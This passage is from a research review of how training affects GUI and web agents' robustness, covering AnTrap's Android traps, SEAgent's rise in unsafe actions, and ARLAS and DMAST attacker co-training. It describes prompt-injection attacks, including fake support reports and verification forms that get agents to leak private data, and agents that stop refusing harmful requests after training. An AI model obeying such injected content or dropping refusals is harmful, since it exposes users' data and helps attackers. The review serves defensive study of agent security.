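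The size comparison is between different models, and size is not the same thing as RL training. The reasoning comparison changes only the reasoning budget of a single model, so it is better evidence of cause and effect, but it shows the effect of the reasoning budget rather than of RL. If RL also leads a GUI agent to reason for longer, it might have a similar effect, but Cuvin and colleagues did not test this.

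Some of the observed failures are ones that better reasoning ought to fix. One agent recognised that a consent question used a deceptive double negative and decided against sharing personal data, but then chose the answer that shared it.

### The same agent before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studied SEAgent, a desktop agent that other researchers had trained from the GUI model UI-TARS-7B-DPO. During that training, a second model set increasingly difficult tasks, and the agent practised them in real software and learned from its failures. Shao and colleagues ran the models from before and after this training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the agent completed an unsafe action.

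| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Phishing emails | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |

The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, stayed at zero in one, and fell for reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. Because one model was built directly from the other, this comparison comes much closer to showing an effect of task training than any comparison between unrelated models.

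The test is small, with 140 cases in ten categories, or about 14 per category. The two phishing-website rates cannot be shares of the same number of cases. For instance, 18.2% fits 2 out of 11, while 71.4% fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14. The versions therefore seem to have had different numbers of scored attempts, and a few cases could have changed the result a lot. The test also had no separate category for pop-ups.

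Greater skill may again explain part of the rise. Shao and colleagues say that the original agent avoided phishing sites and that training destroyed this awareness of risk, but in their printed example the original agent got stuck before it reached the risky step. Skill is unlikely to be the only reason, though. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and the rate of unsafe intent rose in most categories too.

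The overall figure also includes cases in which the user asks for something harmful. In one case, the agent refused before training to put a horrific picture into a video meant to frighten people on social media, but complied after training. No longer refusing harmful requests is a different failure from being deceived by a web page, and an agent could have either one without the other.

The same paper also reports lost refusals in models that were rewarded for correctly solving coding problems they had set themselves. One 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before this training and 0.6% afterwards. The training problems didn't have to involve malware for this to happen. This makes it more plausible that rewarding task success can erode caution learned earlier in training, but it doesn't show how often a GUI agent would click a fake dialog.

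A better test would train one model in a clean environment, show it the same pop-ups and injections before and after training, and record attempts separately from completed attacks. Two later experiments used parts of this design. Gan and colleagues trained Android agents with and without added traps, and Hashmi and colleagues first trained their web agent on clean pages, then introduced an attacker.

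## Android agents trained with and without traps

AnTrap, a benchmark that Gan and colleagues released in August 2026, comes closer to a controlled test than the SEAgent comparison. The researchers trained the same two GUI agents in an ordinary Android environment and in one with added traps, then ran each version on the same tasks. Most of the traps are accidents of ordinary phone use, and none involves an attacker. The experiment therefore tests how agents handle interruptions, and gives only indirect evidence of how training affects an agent's response to a fake login page.

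### How the traps get into the phone

AnTrap builds on *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 116 everyday tasks in 20 apps on an emulated phone, such as adding a calendar event or sending a text message. A program usually judges success from the phone's own data, for instance by checking that the new event exists. Each task is a template whose names, dates and other details are set by a random seed. Gan and colleagues wrote another 120 tasks for the same families of apps, bringing the total to 236, and checked them by hand.

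To choose realistic traps, the researchers first had three GUI agents attempt 600 everyday tasks on physical phones. Two of the researchers then reviewed the recordings step by step for problems. They sorted the problems into four layers, according to where each enters the agent's loop.

| Layer | Trap type | What AnTrap does |
|---|---|---|
| State | External interruption | Opens a pop-up over the current app |
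| State | Visual obscuration | Blurs or covers part of the screenshot |
| Thinking | Temporal conflict | Substitutes an old screenshot, by default from three steps earlier |
| Thinking | Visual hallucination | Rewrites labels in the screenshot, such as "Save" to "Delete" |
| Action | Grounding error | Moves the agent's tap by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction |
| Action | Type mismatch | Turns a tap into a long press, or reverses a swipe |
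| Action | Intent deviation | Taps a different button or types the wrong text |
| Round | State deadlock | Drops all of the agent's actions for one or more steps |
| Round | Context disruption | Presses the home or recent-apps button |
| Round | Loop | Presses the back button every second step |

The pop-ups come from a purpose-built app on the emulator. When the test program sends it a command, the app draws a permission dialog, a dialog in the middle of the screen, a notification banner or a full-screen advertisement on top of whatever is open. Their text comes from a bank of 92 prompts, or the agent's own model writes it to suit the app in use. For visual obscuration, a program edits only the screenshot the agent receives, covering a single button or 10% to 30% of the screen.

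The traps also differ in what they leave in the agent's history. A pop-up stays in the history like any other screen. An old or relabelled screenshot is removed, but the agent's response to it remains. When AnTrap moves or drops a tap, the history still contains the action the agent intended, so the agent can discover the problem only from the next screenshot.

Each step has a 16% chance of a trap, with at most one trap per attempt. If an attempt ends before a trap appears, the program discards it and tries again, up to ten times. Quick attempts are more likely to be discarded, so slower attempts are overrepresented in the trapped scores. This may exaggerate the effect of the traps a little, though the program needed only 1.3 tries on average.

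### Why the tasks have to stay solvable

Gan and colleagues require that a trap never make the task impossible. Without this rule, a low score could mean either that the agent was fragile or that the task was impossible. An impossible task would also provide no training signal.

Traps appear only in the first 80% of the original step budget, and the budget then grows by 15% to give the agent time to recover. For a sample of tasks, human checkers assessed whether the original task was solvable, whether it remained solvable with the trap, and whether the trap could plausibly occur on a real phone. In that sample, 91% of tasks met all three conditions, and the researchers revised the rest.

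The human baseline is good evidence that the rule holds for most traps. People who had practised beforehand completed 94.1% of the original tasks and between 92.4% and 94.1% with each of six trap types. The other four (the two thinking traps, intent deviation and loops) have no human score. Intent deviation looks the most doubtful because it redirects taps, preferably to buttons with the opposite meaning. If it moves a tap from "Cancel" to "Confirm" on a deletion prompt, it might delete something the task needs.

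For deceptive elements, the rule would have to be stricter than requiring that the agent can finish. There must be a way to finish without helping the attacker, as with the hazards that Kang and colleagues planted.

### Scores before training

Gan and colleagues tested 16 models and counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts, so the scores are higher than single-attempt rates. GUI-Owl-7B scored 43.2% under interruptions, but if the attempts are independent, it could have succeeded in as few as 17% of single attempts.

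| Agent | No trap | External interruption | State deadlock | Loop | Average over trap types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | – | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 60.2% | 55.5% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
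| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7% | 59.3% | 54.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 35.6% | 47.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 28.0% | 23.7% | 20.8% | 21.8% |

All 16 models did worse on average with traps, and explicit reasoning didn't protect them. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1 points in its thinking version and 5.8 in its ordinary version. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost only 1.7 points to interruptions, but it completed less than a third of the tasks to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. Newer models have since replaced the proprietary ones among the 16.

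A few scores rose when a trap was present. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, for example, went from 64.8% to 66.9% when part of the screen was obscured. This could be due to chance or to the extra 15% of steps that come with a trap.

### Clean training against trap training

The researchers then used GRPO to train GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two open models built for GUI use, on 600 tasks with eight rollouts per task and the task-only reward of 1 or 0. They trained each model once in the clean environment and in ten separate runs that each added a different trap type, keeping the other settings the same. The trap-training score for each type therefore comes from a model that was trained with only that type of trap.

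| Agent and training | No trap | External interruption | Clean-to-interrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B, before | 63.1% | 43.2% | 19.9 points |
| GUI-Owl-7B, clean training | 69.9% | 45.3% | 24.6 points |
| GUI-Owl-7B, trap training | 69.5% | 54.2% | about 15.3 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, before | 29.7% | 28.0% | 1.7 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, clean training | 36.0% | 29.2% | 6.8 points |
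| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trap training | 35.6% | 36.4% | about −0.8 points |

The gaps after trap training are approximate because the paper gives the no-trap score only as an average over the ten trap-trained models. The slightly negative gap for UI-TARS is probably best read as zero.

Clean training helped GUI-Owl complete 16 more of the 236 ordinary tasks but only 5 more of the interrupted ones, so the gap between the two widened. Trap training helped it complete 26 more interrupted tasks, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. UI-TARS completed 15 more ordinary tasks and 3 more interrupted ones after clean training, and 20 more interrupted ones after trap training.

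The gap would widen somewhat as GUI-Owl's ordinary score rose, even if interruptions kept lowering its score by the same proportion. Before training, its score under interruptions was 68% of its ordinary score. At that ratio, clean training would have raised the interrupted score to about 47.9%. It reached only 45.3%, but the difference is about six tasks, so I wouldn't conclude that clean training made GUI-Owl more easily disrupted. It's safer to conclude that most of its new skill didn't carry over to interrupted tasks.

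Differences of two or three points mean little on a benchmark of this size. *AndroidWorld* reports scores of 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% for one agent with three different random seeds. AnTrap fixes the seed and takes the best of three attempts, which should reduce the noise, but each kind of training was run only once per model. The pattern across all ten trap types is more convincing.

| Trap type | GUI-Owl-7B, clean training | GUI-Owl-7B, trap training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, clean training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trap training |
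|---|---|---|---|---|
| External interruption | +2.1 | +11.0 | +1.2 | +8.4 |
| Visual obscuration | +1.3 | +8.9 | +1.3 | +8.1 |
| Temporal conflict | +1.2 | +5.1 | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| Visual hallucination | +0.8 | +5.1 | +0.8 | +4.2 |
| Grounding error | +3.4 | +8.1 | +3.0 | +7.6 |
| Type mismatch | +3.0 | +8.5 | +3.0 | +7.6 |
| Intent deviation | −1.7 | +3.4 | +0.4 | +5.5 |
| State deadlock | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
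| Context disruption | +1.2 | +2.9 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| Loop | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points. Clean training added 6.8 and 6.3 points on ordinary tasks, but an average of only 1.2 and 1.3 points on trapped ones. The gap between ordinary and trapped tasks widened for every trap type in both models. All ten gaps for a model depend on the same no-trap score, so they aren't independent evidence. But the trap-trained models gained about as much on ordinary tasks (6.4 and 5.9 points on average), so a lucky score in the clean run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

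Agents trained with traps did better than agents trained without them on every type of trap. For interruptions, obscured screens, grounding errors and type mismatches, the gain was larger than on ordinary tasks, which narrowed the gap between performance on tasks with traps and on ordinary tasks. For the other six types the gap grew, even though the agent had trained on that type of trap.

### Why deadlocks and loops barely improved

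Gan and colleagues attribute the weak results on deadlocks, context disruptions and loops to agents' reliance on the current step. They argue that an agent has to connect what it sees with what happened earlier and monitor its progress over many steps to escape. Simpler explanations need to be ruled out first.

One possible explanation is that the agent runs out of time. A deadlock lasts between one step and a quarter of the original step budget. AndroidWorld's default budget is ten times a task's complexity rating, according to *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026). If AnTrap uses this default, a task rated 2 gets 20 steps, and a deadlock takes up one to five of them, or three on average. The 15% extension adds three steps, so the agent still has 20 usable steps after an average deadlock and 18 after the longest. AndroidWorld's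 budgets are typically about twice what a person needs, so lost time probably isn't the main problem, though it could still hurt an agent that normally uses almost every step.

A lack of successes to learn from does not explain the small gain on deadlocks. Before training, GUI-Owl completed 42.4% of tasks with a deadlock and 43.2% with an interruption, yet trap training added only 2.5 points on deadlocks and 11.0 on interruptions. UI-TARS gained 7.6 points on grounding errors despite starting at only 17.8%.

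The length of the disturbance doesn't explain it either. According to the paper, agents can learn to handle single-step traps but mostly can't learn to handle multi-step ones. But context disruption, as the appendix describes it, is a single press of the home or recent-apps button, and the agent can reopen the app with one action. GUI-Owl's score still fell from 63.1% to 26.3%, its worst result on any trap, and trap training recovered only 2.9 points. In one recorded attempt to delete several expenses, the agent responded to the disruption by wrongly concluding that it had finished.

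That supports the authors' view that the difficulty lies in keeping track of the task. It is less clear that agents pay too little attention to their history, since they may instead trust it too much. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests Android agents under interruptions, describes a run in which a shopping app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, went back to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. The researchers think it relied on its record of having already typed it. In a deadlock, the agent's record similarly contains a tap on "Save" that never reached the phone. An agent has to compare its record with the screen, and AnTrap's scores can't show which of the two it neglected.

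The reward may be part of the problem. GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so the agent gets no more credit for noticing that a tap had no effect than for any other step.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, directly rewarded an agent for recognising whether its actions had worked. They cite a count of 1,265 task runs in which repeated, ineffective actions caused 72.3% of the failures. Their agent, VeriGUI, predicts the effect of each action, then reports at the next step whether the screen changed as expected. They made failure examples by pairing an unchanged screen with a history that recorded the action as carried out, which is much like AnTrap's deadlock. They first trained the model to imitate good responses, then applied GRPO to recorded data. The reward for each report was +1 if it was correct, −0.5 if it missed a success, and −2 if it claimed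 success when nothing had changed. The total reward combined this, at half weight, with a reward for choosing the right action.

On tests with such failures, the 7-billion-parameter version chose a correct recovery action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS-7B. This suggests that agents can learn at least part of the missing skill, but the new reward may not explain the difference, because the two models also differ in their other training. UI-TARS-7B repeated failed actions least often, in 13.4% of cases, so an agent can avoid repeating itself without knowing what to do instead. Recovering from a missed tap is also different from recovering from a frozen phone, where the original tap may have been right and the agent only needs to try it again later.

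Loops are the hardest case to interpret. While a loop runs, the back button undoes some of the agent's progress, and the agent cannot stop the loop. It is unclear from the appendix how many presses make up one trap. Without a human score, it is hard to tell how much of the failure to improve is due to the agents and how much to the trap.

### One agent for all ten traps

Any of these problems can occur in ordinary phone use, so a developer would want one agent that handles them all. In a supplementary experiment, Gan and colleagues tried this by training one model per base agent with traps chosen at random from all ten types. They kept the 600 tasks, eight rollouts and binary reward.

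| Agent after mixed-trap training | No trap | External interruption | Clean-to-interrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 69.1% | 46.2% | 22.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.6% | 30.1% | 5.5 points |

Mixed training lost most of the benefit of specialist training. Averaged over the ten trap types, it added 1.4 points for each model, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 from clean training. The specialists had gained 5.6 and 5.1 points on their own traps. For both agents, the gap under interruptions was wider after mixed training than before any training.

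The authors think that mixing spread the training signal too thinly and that the agents may need more examples. This is plausible, since each trap type got about a tenth of the practice it had in a dedicated run. The mixture may also have made comparisons within a group less informative. Suppose one rollout of a task has a blurred button and succeeds, while another has a loop and fails. GRPO will reinforce the actions in the first, even if the only difference was the trap. Giving all eight rollouts of a task the same trap would test this second explanation.

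Either way, the agents in the dedicated runs seem to have learned specific responses more than a general ability to recover. If practice with one kind of trap had helped much with the others, mixing them should have hurt performance less.

### What the agents may have learned

As with the cookie notices in RiskWebWorld, the reward doesn't depend on how the agent gets rid of a pop-up. An agent could gain 11 points under interruptions by learning to accept every dialog, a habit that attackers exploit with fake dialogs.

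*D-GARA* gives some evidence of how agents behave without this training. When an interruption offered both an easy option and a more complicated one, such as "Close" and "Install Now", agents usually closed it. Chen and colleagues then removed the easy option, so the agent had to install the update and navigate back to the task. The figures below are the share of tasks the agent completed with the interruption, out of those it could complete without one.

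| Agent | Two buttons | Only the complicated option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.2% | 41.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 82.4% | 9.3% |

An agent that closes every dialog is fairly safe from deceptive ones, but it fails when the task requires it to accept something. Nobody has reported which buttons the AnTrap agents pressed before and after training, though these counts would be useful and easy to collect.

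The test tasks also closely resemble the training tasks. The 600 training tasks are the original tasks with new details, such as a different date or title. Gan and colleagues checked them by hand and excluded overlaps with the test set, but an agent may still have practised adding one calendar event and then been tested on adding another. This similarity may inflate the gains from both clean and trap training, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between them because it affects both alike.

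Overlap between the training and test pop-ups is more of a concern because it would favour only the trap-trained agent. The paper describes one bank of 92 prompts and doesn't mention a separate set for testing, so some of the 11-point gain could come from familiarity with those dialogs. Testing the interruption specialist on new pop-ups, and on the other nine trap types, would show how far its skill extends.

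### Other environments with interruptions

*D-GARA* (2025), a preprint, only tests agents, using 152 tasks in popular shopping, social media, video, map and travel apps. Like AnTrap, it uses a separate app to draw the pop-ups, but it opens them when certain words appear on the screen. A location request, for example, appears in a map app. The agent's choice can also affect what happens next. Accepting the location request opens the phone's settings page, and refusing it closes the map app. According to the preprint, network and battery or temperature alerts make up about 71% of the interruptions.

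Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80.3% of tasks without interruptions and 68.4% with them, while AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 59.9% to 27.0%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B's developers had trained it for phone use, partly by reinforcement learning. Its larger drop is consistent with AnTrap's finding that ordinary training does little for robustness, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish this.

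*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds nine kinds of disturbance to OSWorld's desktop tasks, including pop-ups, resolution changes, minimised windows and lost network connections. The paper describes these as common problems without adversarial intent. But its pop-ups reuse the design from the 2024 pop-up study and include an instruction to click at a given point, so they resemble an attack more than a battery warning would.

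They also trained an agent, starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and running GRPO with four rollouts per task, each with randomly chosen visual disturbances. If all the rollouts failed, they replaced one with an earlier success so that the group still provided a training signal. They then added an "onlooker", a separate role that the same trained model fills by default. The onlooker describes what has changed on the screen and checks for errors before the task begins.

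| Agent | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 13.9 points |
| With training and onlooker | 27.8% | 21.5% | 6.3 points |

Success with pop-ups doubled, and the gap more than halved. But the main results don't include an agent trained only in a clean environment, and they combine the effect of training with that of the onlooker. Sun and colleagues found that removing either the training or the onlooker lowered performance. They also drew their 128 training tasks from the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

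AgentHijack doesn't follow AnTrap's rule that tasks must stay solvable. One disturbance cuts the internet connection, and another locks the screen with a password the agent doesn't know. The onlooker can report these errors and ask for the environment to be reset. Part of the improvement on locked screens, from 10.5% to 20.2%, therefore comes from this outside help rather than from the agent coping better by itself.

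Developers can also expose agents to interruptions by training them on real phones. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 physical devices and 150 apps, built partly because simulated phones don't reproduce the frequent pop-ups in Chinese apps. Tasks on real phones can become unsolvable if a service goes down or an account stops working, so a model reviews each attempt and separates the agent's mistakes from failures of the phone, the app or the network. The agent hands control to the user for CAPTCHAs and asks for confirmation of payments, so the training includes some interruptions that it should not try to clear on its own.

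## Training a web agent against an attacker that writes fake forms

The traps in AnTrap were accidental and did not change as the agent learned, but an attacker who sees an agent ignore one fake form can write a better one. Two related Google projects prepared web agents for such an attacker by co-training, in which an attacker model and the agent learn by competing with each other. In ARLAS, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2025, the attacker adds text to the accessibility tree. In DMAST, from March 2026, Liu and colleagues let the attacker put working forms and dialogs into the page itself. In both projects, an attack succeeds if the agent leaks any of the made-up private data it holds for its user.

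### An attacker that adds text to the tree

ARLAS runs in BrowserGym, a set of web tasks in which the agent reads each page only as an accessibility tree. At every step, the attacker receives the user's task, the current tree, and the agent's past and available actions. The attacker writes a short text, and a program inserts it into the tree at a random line. The agent then chooses an action. If the action contains private data, the attempt ends and the attacker wins. Otherwise, the page updates and the attacker writes a new text, for up to five steps.

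In the paper's example, the user wants the cheapest flight on a certain date. The attacker writes text claiming that the site needs a support report containing the user's details. The agent treats the report as a step it must complete before booking, so it types the user's ID and email address into a field.

After the imitation warm-up, the agent and attacker train on 128 tasks, and GRPO updates each on its own reward. Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, but the attacker also gets −1 when the agent fails a task without giving up the data, so the attacker gains only by obtaining the data.

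While learning to resist one kind of attack, the agent may forget how to resist an older kind. The attacker can then return to the older kind, the agent has to relearn its defence, and the cycle may repeat. ARLAS therefore saves a copy of the attacker at every iteration and draws the agent's opponent from all the copies with equal probability. By the fifteenth iteration, the newest attacker takes part in only about one rollout in fifteen. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, which pushes it to look for attacks that beat current defences. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues train both sides against past opponents.

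### What the Gemma agent learned

Wang and colleagues tested agents from several stages of training against attackers from several stages, on tasks that neither had practised. The table gives attack success rates for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

| Attacker | Untrained agent | Agent after imitation | Agent after 15 RL iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 3% |
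| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| After 5 RL iterations | 29% | 30% | 19% |
| After 10 RL iterations | 44% | 45% | 25% |
| After 15 RL iterations | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Training raised the attacker's success rate against the untrained agent from 2% to 55%. A developer who had tested that agent only with the untrained attacker would therefore have thought it nearly safe. The trained agent resisted the final attacker better than the untrained agent did, but it still leaked data in more than a third of attempts.

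Every attempt ends in a leak, a safe completion or a harmless failure. Against the final attacker, the untrained agent leaked in 55% of attempts and safely completed the task in 15%. The trained agent leaked in 37% and safely completed the task in 33%. Both agents failed harmlessly in the remaining 30%, so there is no sign that the trained agent became safer by giving up more often.

The imitation stage made the agent more capable but less safe against weak attackers. Success without an attack rose from 38% to 50%, while leaks rose from 2% to 6% against the untrained attacker and from 16% to 22% against the attacker at the same stage. The demonstrations included attempts in which the agent had resisted an attack, so the training wasn't entirely attack-free, but the increase in leaks fits the idea that an agent that gets better at filling in forms will also fill in more fake ones. RL then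 reduced the leaks.

### A comparison with clean training

ARLAS also includes a control agent that received only clean training, in which it was trained to complete tasks with no adversarial learning. Wang and colleagues trained a second agent against only the latest attacker and a third by automated red-teaming, in which a fixed model writes attacks and revises the ones that fail. They then tested every agent against four attackers: the untrained attacker, ARLAS's final attacker and two from other training methods.

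| Gemma 3 12B agent | Success without attack | Success against ARLAS attacker | Gap | Leaks to ARLAS attacker | Average leaks, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38% | 15% | 23 points | 55% | 19% |
| Trained on tasks only | 59% | 26% | 33 points | 48% | 19% |
| Automated red-teaming | 57% | 34% | 23 points | 39% | 15% |
| Latest attacker only | 55% | 33% | 22 points | 41% | 15% |
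| All past attackers (ARLAS) | 56% | 35% | 21 points | 34% | 12% |

(The last row comes from a separate set of runs, which is why it shows 34% leaks where the earlier table has 37%.)

Training on tasks alone raised ordinary success by 21 points but did not change the average leak rate. Leaks to the strongest attacker fell from 55% to 48%, while leaks to the untrained attacker rose from 2% to 6%. For this model, training on tasks alone did not make the agent clearly safer or more susceptible.

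The gap between clean and attacked success follows a similar pattern to AnTrap's, though here the disruptions come from an attacker rather than accidents. It widened from 23 to 33 points after task-only training but stayed at about 23 after ARLAS. In relative terms, however, task-only training did not make the agent more vulnerable. The untrained agent kept 39% of its ordinary success under attack, the task-only agent 44%, and the ARLAS agent about 63%.

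Training against all past attackers seems to have helped modestly. The ARLAS agent's leak rate averaged 12%, compared with 15% for the agent trained against only the latest attacker. Most of that difference comes from tests against ARLAS's own attacker, whose earlier versions the ARLAS agent had trained against. But the ARLAS agent also had the lowest leak rate, or tied for it, against the two attackers from other methods. The comparison doesn't establish that forgetting explains the difference, since practice against more varied opponents could help even an agent that forgets nothing.

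The Gemma agents were also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that work through function calls. Attack success fell from 6.3% for the untrained model to 5.4% after ARLAS, and task success rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. Training on tasks only instead raised attack success to 8.0% and lowered task success to 21.4%. These differences are small, but they are weak evidence against the idea that training on web tasks alone makes an agent more careful elsewhere.

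### The Qwen agent leaked more

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba that was much harder to fool from the start. Against the final attacker, its safe completions rose from 30% to 38%, but its leaks also rose from 12% to 17%.

The paper concludes that ARLAS made agents more secure, and for Qwen on AgentDojo, attack success fell slightly, from 1.6% to 1.4%. On the web tasks, however, leaks rose by 5 percentage points. Completions rose by 8 points, and harmless failures fell from 58% of attempts to 45%. An agent that had become more active but no more careful would produce this pattern.

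The final attacker may also have specialised. It trained against the latest agent at every iteration, so it was not rewarded for retaining attacks that worked only on the untrained model. Its attacks may therefore have been less effective against the untrained Qwen. If so, the 12% and the 17% partly reflect how well the attacker suits each agent, and the comparison understates what the agent learned. Testing both versions against a strong attacker trained on neither would help to settle this.

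### How varied the attacks became

An attacker that keeps writing the same message would teach the agent to ignore that message and little else. To measure variety, Wang and colleagues converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. At each iteration, they then calculated the average distance between all pairs of attacks written so far:

$$\text{average distance} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{a=1}^{N} \sum_{b=1}^{N} \cos(v_a, v_b)$$

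Here $N$ is the number of attacks that all the attackers have written so far, and $v_a$ is the embedding of attack $a$. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as those directions diverge. The average distance rose steadily during RL for both Gemma and Qwen.

Pooling the attacks makes sense because the agent trains against all the past attackers. However, the average distance can rise even if no single attacker's attacks become more varied. Suppose each attacker repeated one template, and any two attackers' templates were 0.8 apart. The average would be 0.4 after two attackers and 0.6 after four. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the attacks work.

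Liu and colleagues measured variety within each iteration of DMAST, which avoids the first problem. The attacks shared fewer phrases as training went on. When the researchers used keywords to sort the attacks into 15 types, such as fake logins and session-expiry notices, they found 465 different combinations of types in the first iteration and 523 in the tenth. Entropy, which measures how evenly the types occur, rose only from 3.21 at the start to 3.27 at the end. Most of the added variety was therefore in the wording and in how the attacker combined familiar tricks.

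In the examples, the attacks became more specific to the task after self-play, which these counts don't capture well. Before self-play, the attacker mostly produced generic password requests unrelated to the task. Afterwards, it mentioned items on the page by name. In one attempt, it spread the deception over two steps, first showing a notice that the user's instructions had changed, then an error message about the item the agent was dragging, with a form asking for the user's name and email address.

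### Fake forms in the page itself

ARLAS's attacker can only write text, and its agent never sees an image of the page. Wang and colleagues named visual injections as a next step, and DMAST, which shares two authors with ARLAS, adds them. The DMAST agent receives both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. At each step, the attacker chooses a spot on the page and writes HTML, the code that defines a page's contents, with styling to control its size, colour and position. The program runs this code in the live browser, captures a new screenshot and tree, and removes the additions before the next step.

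The screenshot and the tree match because they come from the same altered page. A fake password box looks right on the screen and has a normal entry in the tree, with a label and a number that the agent can use to type into the box. The attacker sees the task, the clean page and the agent's past actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the private data.

In one recorded attempt, the user asks the agent to enter a date and submit it. The attacker adds a red box that reports a problem with the date format and asks for an email address to verify the account. The agent reasons that it must deal with the verification before it can set the date, so it enters the address.

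### Screenshots and text

Before training, Liu and colleagues tested whether a visible form fools an agent more often than the same form in text. Gemma 3 27B played both agent and attacker on 125 tasks from MiniWob++, a collection of small web exercises such as picking a date or sorting a list. The agent attempted each task eight times, for 1,000 attempts per condition. The attacker always produced a complete form, and the conditions differed only in where the agent could see it.

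| What the agent received | Safe completions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 36.9% | – |
| Form in the tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Form in the screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Form in both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

Adding the form to the screenshot raised attack success by about ten points, several times the standard error. Adding it to the tree as well made no measurable difference. Safe completions fell to about 16% whether the form was in the screenshot, the tree or both, but failures were more often harmless when it was only in the tree.

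Liu and colleagues think the cause is that safety training consists mainly of text, which leaves models unprepared for visual deception. They may be right, but the experiment allows other explanations. When the form was only in the tree, the agent also had a screenshot without it, and this mismatch may have deterred the agent. The reverse mismatch, with the form only in the screenshot, evidently didn't deter it.

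The program detects leaks by string matching, which also affects the screenshot-only result. The agent is supposed to identify a field by its number in the tree, but a form that appears only in the screenshot has no number. The program still records a leak when the agent tries to type private data, even into a genuine field or one that doesn't exist. The 34.4% is therefore closer to the rate of attempted leaks than to the rate at which an attacker would have received data. When the form was in both the screenshot and the tree, the agent could type into a field in the form, and the rate was almost the same.

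*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no clear effect of adding screenshots on attack success. On a calendar site, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 attempts with only the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot as well. With so few successes, these results can't rule out an increase of several percentage points. The comparison also differs from DMAST's because the text-only agent had no clean screenshot to contradict the tree. DMAST provides better evidence that visible forms are more dangerous to an agent that uses both the tree and screenshots, though that evidence comes from a single model on very simple pages.

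### Three stages of training

DMAST trains Gemma 3 12B, with the 27B model as its teacher. For the first stage, the teacher made 4,000 attempts with an attacker and 4,000 without one. Discarding the failures left 4,315 agent steps and 2,963 attacker steps for the smaller model to imitate.

The second stage teaches the agent to act on an attacked page as it would on a clean one. The researchers take successful attempts on clean pages and have the teacher write an attack for every step. Another model, called the oracle, receives both versions of the page and the correct action. It writes a few sentences of reasoning that lead to this action without mentioning the attack. The agent then learns to produce the reasoning and the action from the attacked page alone.

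This gives the agent a correct answer even for attacks that would always have fooled it, which RL alone can't do. But the agent can't learn to close a fake dialog this way, because the correct action comes from the clean page, which has no dialog to close. A phone agent facing a real battery warning usually has to close it, so AnTrap rewards quite different behavior.

In the third stage, self-play, one set of weights acts as both agent and attacker, with different instructions for each role. This halves the memory needed, and Liu and colleagues argue that a model that learns to write attacks also learns to recognise them, though they didn't test this against a version with separate weights. As a side effect, the training also teaches the finished agent to write phishing content when given the right prompt.

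Each iteration of self-play covers 48 tasks, each with its own group of rollouts. Like ARLAS, DMAST reuses past attackers, but it samples recent ones more often. At least half the groups face the newest attacker, and each older one gets roughly half the weight of its successor. An attacker from five iterations back would on average appear in less than one of the 48 groups, so DMAST protects less than ARLAS against the return of very old attacks. All the rollouts in a group face the same attacker, so an agent doesn't get a high advantage just for facing a weak one.

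### Results on familiar and unfamiliar sites

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 28 MiniWoB++ tasks held out from training and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which has more realistic sites that the agent had never trained on. The untrained 27B model was the attacker throughout.

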